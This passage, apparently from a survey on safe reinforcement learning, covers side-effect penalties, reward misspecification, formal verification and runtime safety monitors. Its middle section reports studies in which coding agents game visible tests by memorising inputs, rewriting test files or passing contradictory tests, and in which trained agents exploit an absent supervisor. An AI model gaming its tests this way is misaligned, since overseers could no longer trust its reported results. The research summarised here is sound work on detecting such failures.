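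The penalty failed completely on a navigation task in which the agent only has to find the exit. The agent can walk through fragile green patterns or through robust yellow ones that soon grow back. Without a penalty, it reached the exit in 64% of episodes, with green damage of 0.62. With a penalty of just 0.1, it reached the exit in 6.7% of episodes and the damage rose to 0.65. With a penalty of 0.2, the figures were 3.4% and 0.75. Each figure comes from a single trained agent, so the small increases in damage may be due to chance, but the drop in the success rate is too large for that.

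Later experiments, which Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes, varied $\lambda$ more finely and combined the results in one score:

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero. An agent that also takes 1,000 steps but earns half the reward, with a side-effect measure of 0.2, scores $37.5 - 40 = -2.5$. When the task was to create patterns among spawners, every agent scored below zero at every penalty. On the removal task, small penalties made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects fell only after performance had dropped, so a designer searching for the right penalty weight would not have found one that made the agent both useful and safe.

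One crude penalty failed, but a better one might work. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* trains an agent to preserve its ability to earn an auxiliary reward, which can be defined without reference to green cells.

### Tasks where the best-rewarded policy is unsafe

If every task in a benchmark rewards safe behaviour, an algorithm can score well without being able to put safety first. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) therefore includes both tasks where the policy with the highest return is safe and tasks where it is unsafe.

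Their cruise-control task is of the first kind. A follower must avoid both hitting the leader and falling too far behind, and the best-rewarded policy meets both requirements. In the "pointmesses" task, the agent earns reward for cleaning up messes. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle vanishes and a random number of new messes appear, so the agent can collect extra reward by crashing and then cleaning up.

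Hunt and colleagues compared plain PPO with their method, VSRL, which locates objects in the camera image and replaces any action that a verified model classifies as unsafe. The table gives the median of at least four runs, with unsafe actions totaled over all of training.

| Task | PPO: final reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: final reward | VSRL: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
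| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

VSRL avoided all unsafe actions while giving up almost no reward. But it receives the safety requirement in advance, so this result is not evidence about unstated requirements. The PPO figures are also weaker evidence than the suite's design suggests. In pointmesses, PPO earned slightly less than VSRL, so it did not benefit from the loophole, and both methods struggled with the task. Unsafe actions during training also do not establish that the final policy is unsafe, although Hunt and colleagues report that PPO did not always learn to avoid unsafe objects by the end.

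### Larger networks and sudden failures

A reward can look adequate until a better optimiser is trained on it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a flawed proxy reward and evaluated them on a true reward that the agents never received. They built nine such pairs in simulations of traffic, Covid policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies underweighted a goal, some measured it differently, and one covered only part of the road. They then varied the number of weights in the networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

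In one traffic task, a learned policy controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward includes a short average commute, which the proxy replaces with a high average speed. An example with invented numbers shows how these can conflict. Twenty cars are driving at 25 metres per second, and all of them slow to 22 if the car merges. If it stops on the ramp instead, the average speed of the 21 cars is higher, at $20 \times 25/21 = 23.8$. But over a kilometre, the average commute is 45 seconds if the car merges and at least 52 if it is still waiting on the ramp after 300 seconds. In the experiment, small networks learned to merge and large ones learned to stop.

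True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these it fell suddenly, when networks past a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour. A team that tested a small network and extrapolated would have had no warning. Checking whether the two rewards generally agree would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs per policy and found it positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. The correlation covers only the situations that one policy reaches, and a stronger policy may reach others.

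Miller and colleagues had to double the network's width in their aircraft scenario. The extra capacity had the opposite effect there because their reward included the safety requirement.

The other four proxies did not cause this harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks scored higher on both rewards, since a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints.

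The count of five also depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but cost more. Pan and colleagues defend using cost as the true reward on behalf of patients with little money, but many patients would prefer the more expensive, lower-risk policy, even though it fails the test.

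### Tests withheld from language-model agents

Programmers now apply the same method to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The visible reward is usually a set of automated tests. In most of these benchmarks, the agents can see the tests and try again after failing, but they do not train on them, so the results reflect habits learned in earlier training.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the visible tests so that they contradict the written specification. For instance, a test may require a function to return 5 when the specification implies 4. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, and it is instructed to stop and report such conflicts. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% when one expected result was altered and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short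 programming puzzles with one altered result, it passed 2.9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

Here the tested requirement is fully stated. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a withheld test. Its agents receive a written specification and visible tests of each feature separately, and face hidden tests that combine the features. For a database program, the visible tests might cover joining two tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. Across 30 tasks, every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size, widening at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code.

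Zhao and colleagues call any such gap reward hacking. Some cases are, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an honest attempt whose parts do not work together also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, checked suspicious solutions by hand and found that hidden tests failed some honest attempts and passed some shortcuts. On 145 problems, Anthropic's agent Claude Code wrote six programs that passed every visible test and failed a hidden one, two of which were honest attempts. Another three passed every test, including the hidden ones, with shortcuts that do not solve the problem in general.

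Two studies trained models on the visible score. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it earns reward if a test file passes. It can also cheat by rewriting the test file or changing the target. The researchers kept the true measure, whether the arithmetic is right, out of training. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task.

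In the next experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, before applying the same reinforcement learning. One model that had previously been honest then cheated on 96% of problems. The cheating solutions were in the data because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the visible test. A loophole in the reward therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn to exploit it, but a few examples of cheating beforehand can be enough to make that happen.

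Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on the visible reward in the Gridworlds. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores. After training on the boat race, the two largest earned about 22 visible points per 50-step episode and almost no hidden points. Sailing the course as intended would have earned at most 25 visible points, so their policy was nearly optimal for the visible reward but did not achieve the purpose of the task. In the absent supervisor task, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed a similar failure but did not prevent it.

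The scores on that task also show how the gap between visible and hidden scores can mislead. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 visible and 25 hidden points, which fits a policy that goes around the tile only when the supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini, which was not trained on the task, scored 28 and 13. The gap is again 15, but the low visible score fits an agent that crosses the tile in every episode and is punished in half of them. GPT-5-mini failed to understand the task and was not exploiting the supervisor's absence.

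### Can an agent fail a requirement that nobody stated?

The obvious objection is that such tests are unfair, because an agent that maximises its reward has done what it was trained to do, and failing it for missing a requirement it had no way to learn is unreasonable.

For an agent that learns only from reward, the objection is correct. A second boat race could have the same track and the same reward, but an owner who wants the boat to patrol a single arrow. The agent's experience would be the same in both races, so it would learn the same behaviour and disappoint at least one owner. Its failure is evidence that the reward doesn't specify which behaviour is wanted. Leike and colleagues accept that the tests can seem unfair, but say that one of their purposes is to expose loopholes in the reward, and an agent gaming the reward is a clear sign of one. A test should give the designer of a rejoin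 reward this information.

The test result reflects on the algorithm when the algorithm has some other source of information about what people want, such as a general rule to prefer reversible actions, human feedback, or a written instruction. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a minimal source, testing whether language-model agents can work out an unstated safety objective on five Gridworlds from one-bit warnings of danger. In *ImpossibleBench* the agents had explicit instructions, so a lack of information does not excuse their failures, but the designer still shares the responsibility. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

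Çağatan and Zhao tested the objection by telling one model that its goal in the boat race was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, while a model with more step-by-step reasoning scored 48 without being told the goal. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem, but the one-sentence instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Before it was told the goal, the first model had also earned −20 visible points, so it was hardly exploiting the reward.

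A withheld specification also becomes less useful as the designer responds to its results. Once a designer sees the wingman fail a jet-wash test and adds a penalty for it, the next test measures only whether the penalty works. The same happens more slowly if the designer adds no penalty but tries twenty versions of the reward and keeps the one with the best jet-wash score. Since most designers tune rewards by trial and error, a tester needs several withheld specifications and has to hide at least one from the designer until the policy is final.

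## The view that a requirement has to be proved of the trained policy

People who hold the fourth view want a proof that the finished policy meets the requirement, because a proof is valid however the policy was trained. If engineers prove that the wingman stays at least 150 feet from the lead on every flight from a given set of starting positions, the result holds whether the 150-foot rule was in the reward, in a training constraint or in neither. A withheld specification, by contrast, loses its value as a test once a designer tunes the policy against it.

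Such a proof is possible in principle because the weights are fixed once training stops, which makes the policy an ordinary mathematical function. A verifier is a program that takes the network and a specification and tries to prove that the specification holds. For questions about whole flights, it also needs a model of how the aircraft move, but it never needs the reward. An engineer who thinks of a jet-wash rule after training can therefore check it on the existing network. If the check fails, the engineer can retrain the policy and check again, and the second result is as valid as the first.

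A proof also covers every starting position in the set, including those that no tester would have tried. Each test flight starts from only one position, so even thousands of flights leave others untested.

### Proving something about one command

The simpler kind of question is open-loop, which means that it concerns a single output of the network. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unacceptable outputs $U$, the verifier has to show that

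$$f(x) \notin U \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The verifier may find a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output is in $U$. It may also stop without an answer because it ran out of time or its estimates were too rough.

Since $X$ contains infinitely many inputs, the verifier cannot try them all. Most tools instead calculate bounds on the output. Take a toy network with one input $x$, a sensor error scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU:

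$$a_1 = \max(x, 0), \qquad a_2 = \max(x - 0.5,\ 0), \qquad m = 0.6 - a_1 + 2a_2$$

The output $m$ is the score for holding course minus the score for turning, so the policy holds course as long as $m$ is positive. The smallest value of $m$ is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so no error in this range changes the command.

The crudest way to try to prove this is to bound each neuron separately. Since $a_1$ is at most 1 and $a_2$ is at least 0, $m$ is at least $0.6 - 1 + 0 = -0.4$. This bound is too loose for a proof because it combines $a_1 = 1$, which happens only at $x = 1$, with $a_2 = 0$, which happens only when $x$ is at most 0.5.

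Linear bound propagation avoids some of this looseness by keeping $x$ in the formulas. If a neuron's weighted sum $h$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1

$$\alpha h \ \leq\ \max(h, 0) \ \leq\ \frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}.$$

For the first neuron, the upper line gives $a_1 \leq (x+1)/2$. For the second, the lower line with $\alpha = 0.25$ gives $a_2 \geq 0.25(x - 0.5)$. Substituting both,

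$$m \ \geq\ 0.6 - \frac{x+1}{2} + 0.5\,(x - 0.5) = -0.15.$$

This bound is closer to the true minimum, and no other $\alpha$ gives a better one, but it is still negative. The verifier now splits the range at $x = 0$. In the left half both neurons are zero, so $m = 0.6$. In the right half $a_1$ equals $x$, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $m \geq 0.6 - x + (x - 0.5) = 0.1$. So $m$ is positive in both halves, which completes the proof.

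In a real network, the tool passes such lines through every layer and splits wherever the bounds are too loose. Each neuron can be on or off, so the 512 neurons of the rejoin network have up to $2^{512}$ combinations. Most neurons never switch over a small set of inputs, so the method often works anyway. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

### The 2022 verification competition

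In 2022, verifiers were already reliable on open-loop questions about networks of this size. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest in which 11 teams ran their tools on 12 scored benchmarks. Veena Krish of Stony Brook University contributed the reinforcement learning benchmark. Its networks come from the rejoin task and two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Each problem fixes a state and a limit on sensor noise, and the verifier must determine whether any noise within that limit can change the network's command.

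The three tasks had 296 problems in total. Verifiers proved that the command could not change in 193 of them and found noise that changed it in the other 103. Four of the ten tools that attempted this benchmark solved all 296, and one of them, MN-BaB, took less than six seconds per problem, excluding startup time. The three most successful tools over the whole contest all combined linear bounds with splitting, as in the toy example.

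Three tools gave a total of 47 wrong answers over the whole contest, 41 of them from CGDTest, which searches for counterexamples. It often reported that a property held when another tool had found a violation. The organisers settled such disagreements by asking for the counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, so a proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it.

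The 296 problems measure how steady a command is under noise. They don't test whether the command is a good one or whether it leads to a collision. A changed command may be harmless, as when the wingman starts a turn one step late. A policy that ignored its sensors and flew straight at the lead would pass every check, even though its unchanged command could cause a crash.

### How much of a region has the property

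If a property fails for only a few inputs in a region, a yes-or-no verifier still returns "no" for the whole region. *PREMAP* gives more detail by approximating the preimage, which is the set of inputs that have the property. In one CartPole problem, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2022 contest, could show only that the property failed somewhere. PREMAP found two polytopes (flat-sided regions) in which the property certainly holds, and together they covered 95% of the preimage.

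PREMAP uses the same linear bounds but chooses $\alpha$ to make the region of inputs where they prove the property as large as possible. It then splits the inputs to enlarge this region further. In the toy network, before any splitting, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives the best worst-case bound, −0.15, but this bound is negative everywhere and so doesn't prove the property for any input. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound becomes $0.1 - 0.5x$. Its worst case is −0.4, but it is positive for every $x$ below 0.2, which is 60% of the range.

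For the rejoin network, the property was that the first rudder setting and the first throttle setting both have the highest scores. The researchers tried three input regions of increasing width and stopped refining when the proved part reached 75% of the preimage. The regions required 211, 409 and 677 polytopes and between three and ten minutes. Outer approximations, which contain the whole preimage and some extra inputs, needed at most 43 polytopes and 42 seconds.

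The 75% is the proved share of the preimage, whose size the researchers estimated by random sampling, not the share of the input region that has the property. Suppose the network picks these two settings in 40% of the region. An inner approximation that captures 75% of the preimage then proves the property for 30% of the region. An outer approximation 1.24 times the size of the preimage covers about 50% of the region and proves that the property fails in the rest. The true share is therefore between 30% and about 50%.

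PREMAP can also check a requirement stated as a proportion, for example that the network turns away from the lead in at least 90% of a region. But this is a proportion of the region's volume, which may differ greatly from the proportion of situations the wingman meets. If the policy tends to steer into the remaining 10%, the wingman may spend most of its flight time there.

### From one command to a whole flight

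The 150-foot rule cannot be an open-loop property, because whether a left turn is safe depends on what both aircraft do next. A closed-loop question concerns the network and the aircraft together. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\delta_t$ the sensor error and $h$ the model of the aircraft, each step of the flight is

$$s_{t+1} = h\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t + \delta_t)\big),$$

and the requirement is that no $s_t$ is ever unsafe. As Müller and colleagues note, the contest's reinforcement learning networks came from work on this closed-loop question, in which a program has to solve the open-loop problem again and again. The team behind that work wanted to know the smallest sensor noise that could steer a policy into breaking its safety specification. They measured each error as a share of the input's range and took the largest error at any step as the noise of the whole flight.

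Their method builds a tree of possible flights from one starting state:

1. For each command available in the current state, find the least noise that would make the network choose it. The command the network would choose anyway needs no noise. For any other, ask an open-loop verifier whether noise of up to, say, 50% of the range can produce it, then 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval until it is no wider than 0.01% of the range.
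2. Use the simulator to work out the state that follows each command, and add it to the tree as a branch. Label the branch with the largest noise needed anywhere on the path to it.
3. Continue from the unexplored branch with the smallest label, and stop on reaching an unsafe state.

Starting from the full range, the halving takes about 14 verifier calls per command, so a rejoin policy with 16 commands can need about 200 calls for a single state.

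The order of exploration guarantees the minimum. Suppose one path to a collision needs noise of 2%, 6% and 1% at successive steps, and another needs 4%, 4% and 5%. Their labels are the largest of these values, 6% and 5%. Before the search accepts the second collision, it has explored every state that noise below 5% can reach and found them all safe. So no smaller noise can cause a collision from this starting state within the flight length searched, up to the tolerance of the halving. If the team stops the search early, the policy is still safe under any noise below the smallest remaining label.

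This guarantee is useful because attacks that only search for failures can miss those that occur at much lower noise levels. In CartPole, the team compared their method with three published attacks on 50 trials in which the smallest noise that could cause a failure was 1.6%. Two of the attacks, which use rules of thumb to choose when to disturb the sensors, first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%. A tester who relied on them would have overestimated the policy's tolerance at least eightfold. The third attack, which trains a second network to cause failures, first succeeded at 1.65%, so a good search without a guarantee can also come close to the true minimum.

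### What the search found for the rejoin task

The team ran the search from 16 starting points 500 feet from the lead, spaced along a half circle behind it. All were inside the rejoin region, where a well-trained wingman should hold its place. A flight counted as a failure if the wingman came within 150 feet of the lead, the collision radius. The least noise that caused a failure in any of the 16 runs was 7.1% of the input ranges, or an error of just under 100 feet in the measured positions. The policy tolerated the most noise when the wingman started almost directly behind the lead, probably because it could then avoid a collision without turning sharply.

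In its summary of the whole study, the team reports failures with noise "under 1%" of an input's range. That figure applies to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where the least noise that caused a failure was 0.63%. The rejoin policy withstood more than ten times as much noise.

Even the 7.1% is a worst case. Most of the rejoin failures required the sensors to be wrong in more than three-quarters of the steps, each time by an amount chosen to produce a particular command. Ordinary noise would rarely cause such a sequence of errors, although an attacker who could falsify position signals might.

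The proof covers each of the 16 starting points separately, but not the points between them. A point halfway between two of them might need less noise, and the search cannot rule this out because it treats the simulator as a black box. To address this, the team added an outer search that uses the results so far to guess which starting state is most vulnerable. On ACAS Xu, it came close to the lowest known value after about 110 runs, compared with more than 200 for random choice. But it did not consistently find the lowest value. It settled on 0.65% instead of 0.63%, because the true minimum lay where the required noise jumps abruptly between neighbouring states. With several starting states, the lowest figure found is therefore only an upper limit on the true minimum.

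The method also works only for policies with a short list of commands. The original rejoin task has continuous controls, so the team trained a separate policy with 16 fixed commands. They then replayed the noise sequences on a continuous controller. The wingman came close to the 150-foot radius, but none of the sequences caused a collision. This is weak evidence that the continuous controller is safer, since the sequences exploited weaknesses in the 16-command policy. A search designed for the continuous controller might find sequences that make it collide. Using more commands would make the discrete policy more like the continuous one, but the search tree grows quickly. With 16 commands, there are over a million five-step sequences.

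### Following every flight at once

A reachability tool covers a whole set of starting states by tracking a shape, such as a box, that contains every state the system could be in. At each step, it bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in the shape, then uses the equations of motion to calculate a new shape that contains every possible next state. If the shape never contains an unsafe state, the requirement holds for every flight from the starting set.

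Each new shape has to be slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If every step made the shape 10% wider than necessary, after 40 steps it would be about 45 times as wide as necessary. A tool can split the starting set into smaller pieces to limit this growth, but it then has to analyse each piece.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four such tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows how three of them did on the aerospace benchmarks. "Refuted" means the tool found a flight that breaks the requirement.

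| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set of rotations for 3 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach a given altitude and stay there, over 5 s | Proved | Proved | Unknown |
| Vertical collision avoidance, moderate pilot | Keep 100 ft above or below another aircraft for 10 s | 2 proved, 2 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
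| Vertical collision avoidance, worst-case pilot | The same | 1 proved, 3 refuted | 1 proved, 3 refuted | No result |
| Airplane | Stay within limits on position and angles for 2 s | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Spacecraft docking | Keep to a speed limit for 40 s | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, attempted only the attitude control benchmark from this list. Its results table marks the benchmark as refuted, but the accompanying text describes a successful proof.

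CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set 1% as wide as the original in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

The docking controller is the most similar to the rejoin policy. It was trained by reinforcement learning on the 2D docking task in the same suite, and it also has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Neither of the two tools tested on it timed out. CORA finished in 95 seconds, but the shape it computed had grown too large to rule out a violation, although the simulated flights looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is $0.2 + 0.002054d$ metres per second at a distance of $d$ metres. This requirement is nonlinear in the coordinates that the tools track, because speed and distance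 are both square roots of sums of squares.

The choice of starting states probably also contributes. The closest starting point is 99 metres away, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. A tool that overestimates even slightly cannot rule out a violation. JuliaReach did prove the requirement once the range of starting velocities was halved, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 and leaves a much larger margin.

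The way a policy is trained can make it easier to verify, even if the verifier doesn't use the reward. In another benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with updates that used whole sets of possible inputs instead of single points. CORA proved the requirement for both, but took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the other. JuliaReach succeeded only with the second.

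### Size, time and the model of the aircraft

These successes involve small networks, as critics point out, and no network in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons. But many controllers are small, including the rejoin policy, and open-loop tools can handle much larger networks. In the 2022 contest, α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of the properties allowed changes to only a few pixels. For closed-loop proofs, the number of dimensions can be a greater obstacle than the number of neurons. The rejoin policy has eight inputs, and dividing the range of each into ten would produce 100 million pieces.

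The requirements cover only short runs, which is a more serious limitation. The longest in the table lasts 40 seconds, and the number of commands matters even more than the time. In the competition's version of CartPole, the network gives a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 commands. CORA could prove the requirement only for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, less than 3% of the original volume. Between 2025 and 2026 JuliaReach became much faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of solved and unsolved problems hardly changed.

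A short proof can be extended to cover unlimited time. If every flight that starts in some set stays safe for 20 seconds and ends back inside the set, the same proof applies to the next 20 seconds, and so on. This suits formation flying, where the wingman should settle into one place relative to the lead. However, the shape computed for the end of the 20 seconds has to fit inside the starting one, and the accumulated excess makes that difficult.

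The most basic objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the aircraft. In vertical collision avoidance, the network advises a pilot, who chooses how hard to accelerate. The full requirement covers every choice the pilot may make, but the tools checked a simpler version in which the pilot follows a fixed strategy. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and refuted it for one who always picks the worst. Checking only the first pilot would therefore have missed that the system was unsafe.

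Even small technical assumptions can change whether a policy is found to meet its requirement. In a benchmark with a single pendulum, the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. Immrax can only analyse a network that updates its command continuously, and under that assumption it found a violation.

Defenders of proof reply that test flights in a simulator depend on the same model, and that engineers must at least write down their assumptions to produce a proof. A proof can also allow for some error in the model. One benchmark, a simple car, adds an unknown disturbance to the acceleration, and three of the tools proved the requirement for every disturbance within the stated limits. Wider limits make the result more realistic, but the shapes then grow faster.

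For the rejoin task, engineers would need limits on the wind and the other errors of the Dubins model. They would also have to assume something about the lead, such as a maximum turn rate. If the lead exceeded that rate, the proof would no longer apply to the flight.

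## The view that safety should be enforced while the policy runs

Engineers can correct a neural network's unsafe commands by putting a monitor between the network and the aircraft, instead of proving that the network will fly safely. On this view, the reward should describe only the task, and the monitor should guarantee that the safety constraint is met.

Some fighter aircraft already carry such a system for human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

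A monitor for a neural network works without a model of the network, just as that system works without a model of the pilot. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without verifying the monitor again.

### When it is too late to brake

A monitor that intervenes only when the wingman is 150 feet from the lead can fail, because the wingman may be closing too fast to stop. The monitor needs a safe set, which contains only states from which the aircraft can obey the rule from then on.

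Suppose the wingman is directly behind a lead that flies straight at constant speed. Let $D$ be the distance between them in feet, $v$ the closing speed in feet per second, and 10 feet per second squared the hardest the wingman can brake. It needs $v^2/20$ feet to stop closing, so the state is safe if

$$h = 20\,(D - 150) - v^2 \geq 0.$$

At a closing speed of 50 feet per second, the wingman has to start braking by 275 feet.

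A formula like this gives an explicit safe set. Complicated aircraft may have no known formula, in which case the monitor can simulate a backup manoeuvre at every step. The current state is safe if the simulated flight obeys the rule and ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safely, such as a clear circle in which it can loiter. This implicit method takes more computation during the flight, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead the simulation runs.

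*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* explains that simulating only the policy's next few seconds is not enough, because the simulation may end just before a violation that no backup can still prevent. Monitors can also be too cautious. In the paper's aircraft-following scenario, a standard monitor let the experimental controller fly only 7% of the time, while a learned switching policy let it fly 57% of the time, and neither had a violation. With an obstacle in the way, the standard monitor allowed 78% and the learned policy 53%.

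### Switching and filtering monitors

A switching monitor passes on the policy's command if the next state will be in the safe set, and otherwise switches to a backup controller. In the example, the monitor doesn't intervene until the wingman is almost at 275 feet, and then the backup controller brakes as hard as possible. If control returns to the policy as soon as the state is safe again, the aircraft may alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

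A filtering monitor makes smaller corrections earlier. At each step it solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,u) + \alpha h(s) \geq 0,$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the policy's command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the aircraft receives and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The condition is called a barrier constraint. It lets $h$ fall quickly when $h$ is large, but at $h = 0$ it forbids any further fall, so the aircraft cannot leave the safe set. Several requirements give several barrier constraints.

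For the wingman, let $u$ be its acceleration towards the lead. Then $\dot h = -2v(10 + u)$, and the barrier constraint becomes

$$u \leq \frac{\alpha h}{2v} - 10.$$

The table shows what the filter does with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second if the wingman is closing at 50 feet per second and the policy commands no change of speed.

| Distance (ft) | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed (ft/s²) | Command after filtering |
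|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2,500 | 2.5 | No change of speed |
| 350 | 1,500 | −2.5 | Brake at 2.5 |
| 300 | 500 | −7.5 | Brake at 7.5 |
| 275 | 0 | −10 | Brake at 10 |

A larger $\alpha$ makes the filter step in later and more abruptly.

Like a proof, this guarantee holds only for the model it is based on. If the lead slows by 5 feet per second squared, the wingman's braking reduces the closing speed only half as fast, so the wingman needs 250 feet instead of 125 to stop closing. A wingman that starts braking at 275 feet would end up 25 feet from the lead. Allowing for a braking lead makes the safe set smaller. According to Hobbs and colleagues, finding a large safe set is the main difficulty in building such a filter.

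### The safety-filtering theorem

A common objection is that a monitor limits what the policy can learn and so lowers its return. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter $\phi$ works on the largest possible safe set and has two properties in every state $s$ of that set:

- whatever action $a$ the policy chooses, $\phi(s,a)$ keeps the next state in the set;
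- if $a$ would already do so, $\phi(s,a) = a$.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the reward and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter in place, under the same technical conditions. If a policy's return with the filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible with the filter, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the return of the best policy that is always safe.

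The proof of the last part rests on a simple observation. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$. With the filter in place,

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the filtered action. The filter passes every safe action and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Maximising over all actions with the filter is therefore the same as maximising over the safe actions without it. Both problems give the same equation, which has only one solution.

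The barrier filter in the table is not perfect in this sense, because at 350 feet it triggers braking even though the wingman could hold its speed for another moment and still stop in time. The best policy with such a filter may earn less reward than the best safe policy. The theorem also does not establish how long training takes or guarantee that a neural network will find the best policy.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, reaching a goal among four pillars and driving round a circle inside a walled square. They used SAC with two imperfect filters. One used a learned estimate of whether an action was safe. The other simulated up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy and allowed an action only if the car could then stop without a violation.

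The simulating filter had no violations in either task over five training runs. The filter using the learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. Both filtered methods matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the simulating filter gave the highest return and the fastest learning, probably because driving fast near the walls leads to many crashes without it. The results support the theorem, but a car is an easy case because it can stop. A wingman has no such resting state, so its monitor would need a safe flight path instead.

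In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Oh and colleagues recommend using the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy trains on the system that testers will evaluate. They also report that filtering can prevent violations during training. In *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter for high-dimensional systems, returns fell when the policy did not train through the filter, because PPO could not adapt to the filter's corrections.

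### What happens without the monitor

A policy trained behind a monitor may come to rely on it. In the main experiment on this question, Hamilton and colleagues used PPO and SAC to train 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking tasks used four monitors, which combined either switching or filtering with either an explicit or an implicit safe set. The pendulum task used only the implicit switching monitor. Each trained agent then ran 100 test episodes with the monitor and 100 without.

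The table shows the PPO results for 2D docking with the implicit switching monitor, which enforces speed limits. The last two columns give the average number of steps per episode.

| Training | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off | Steps with intervention, monitor on | Steps over a limit, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
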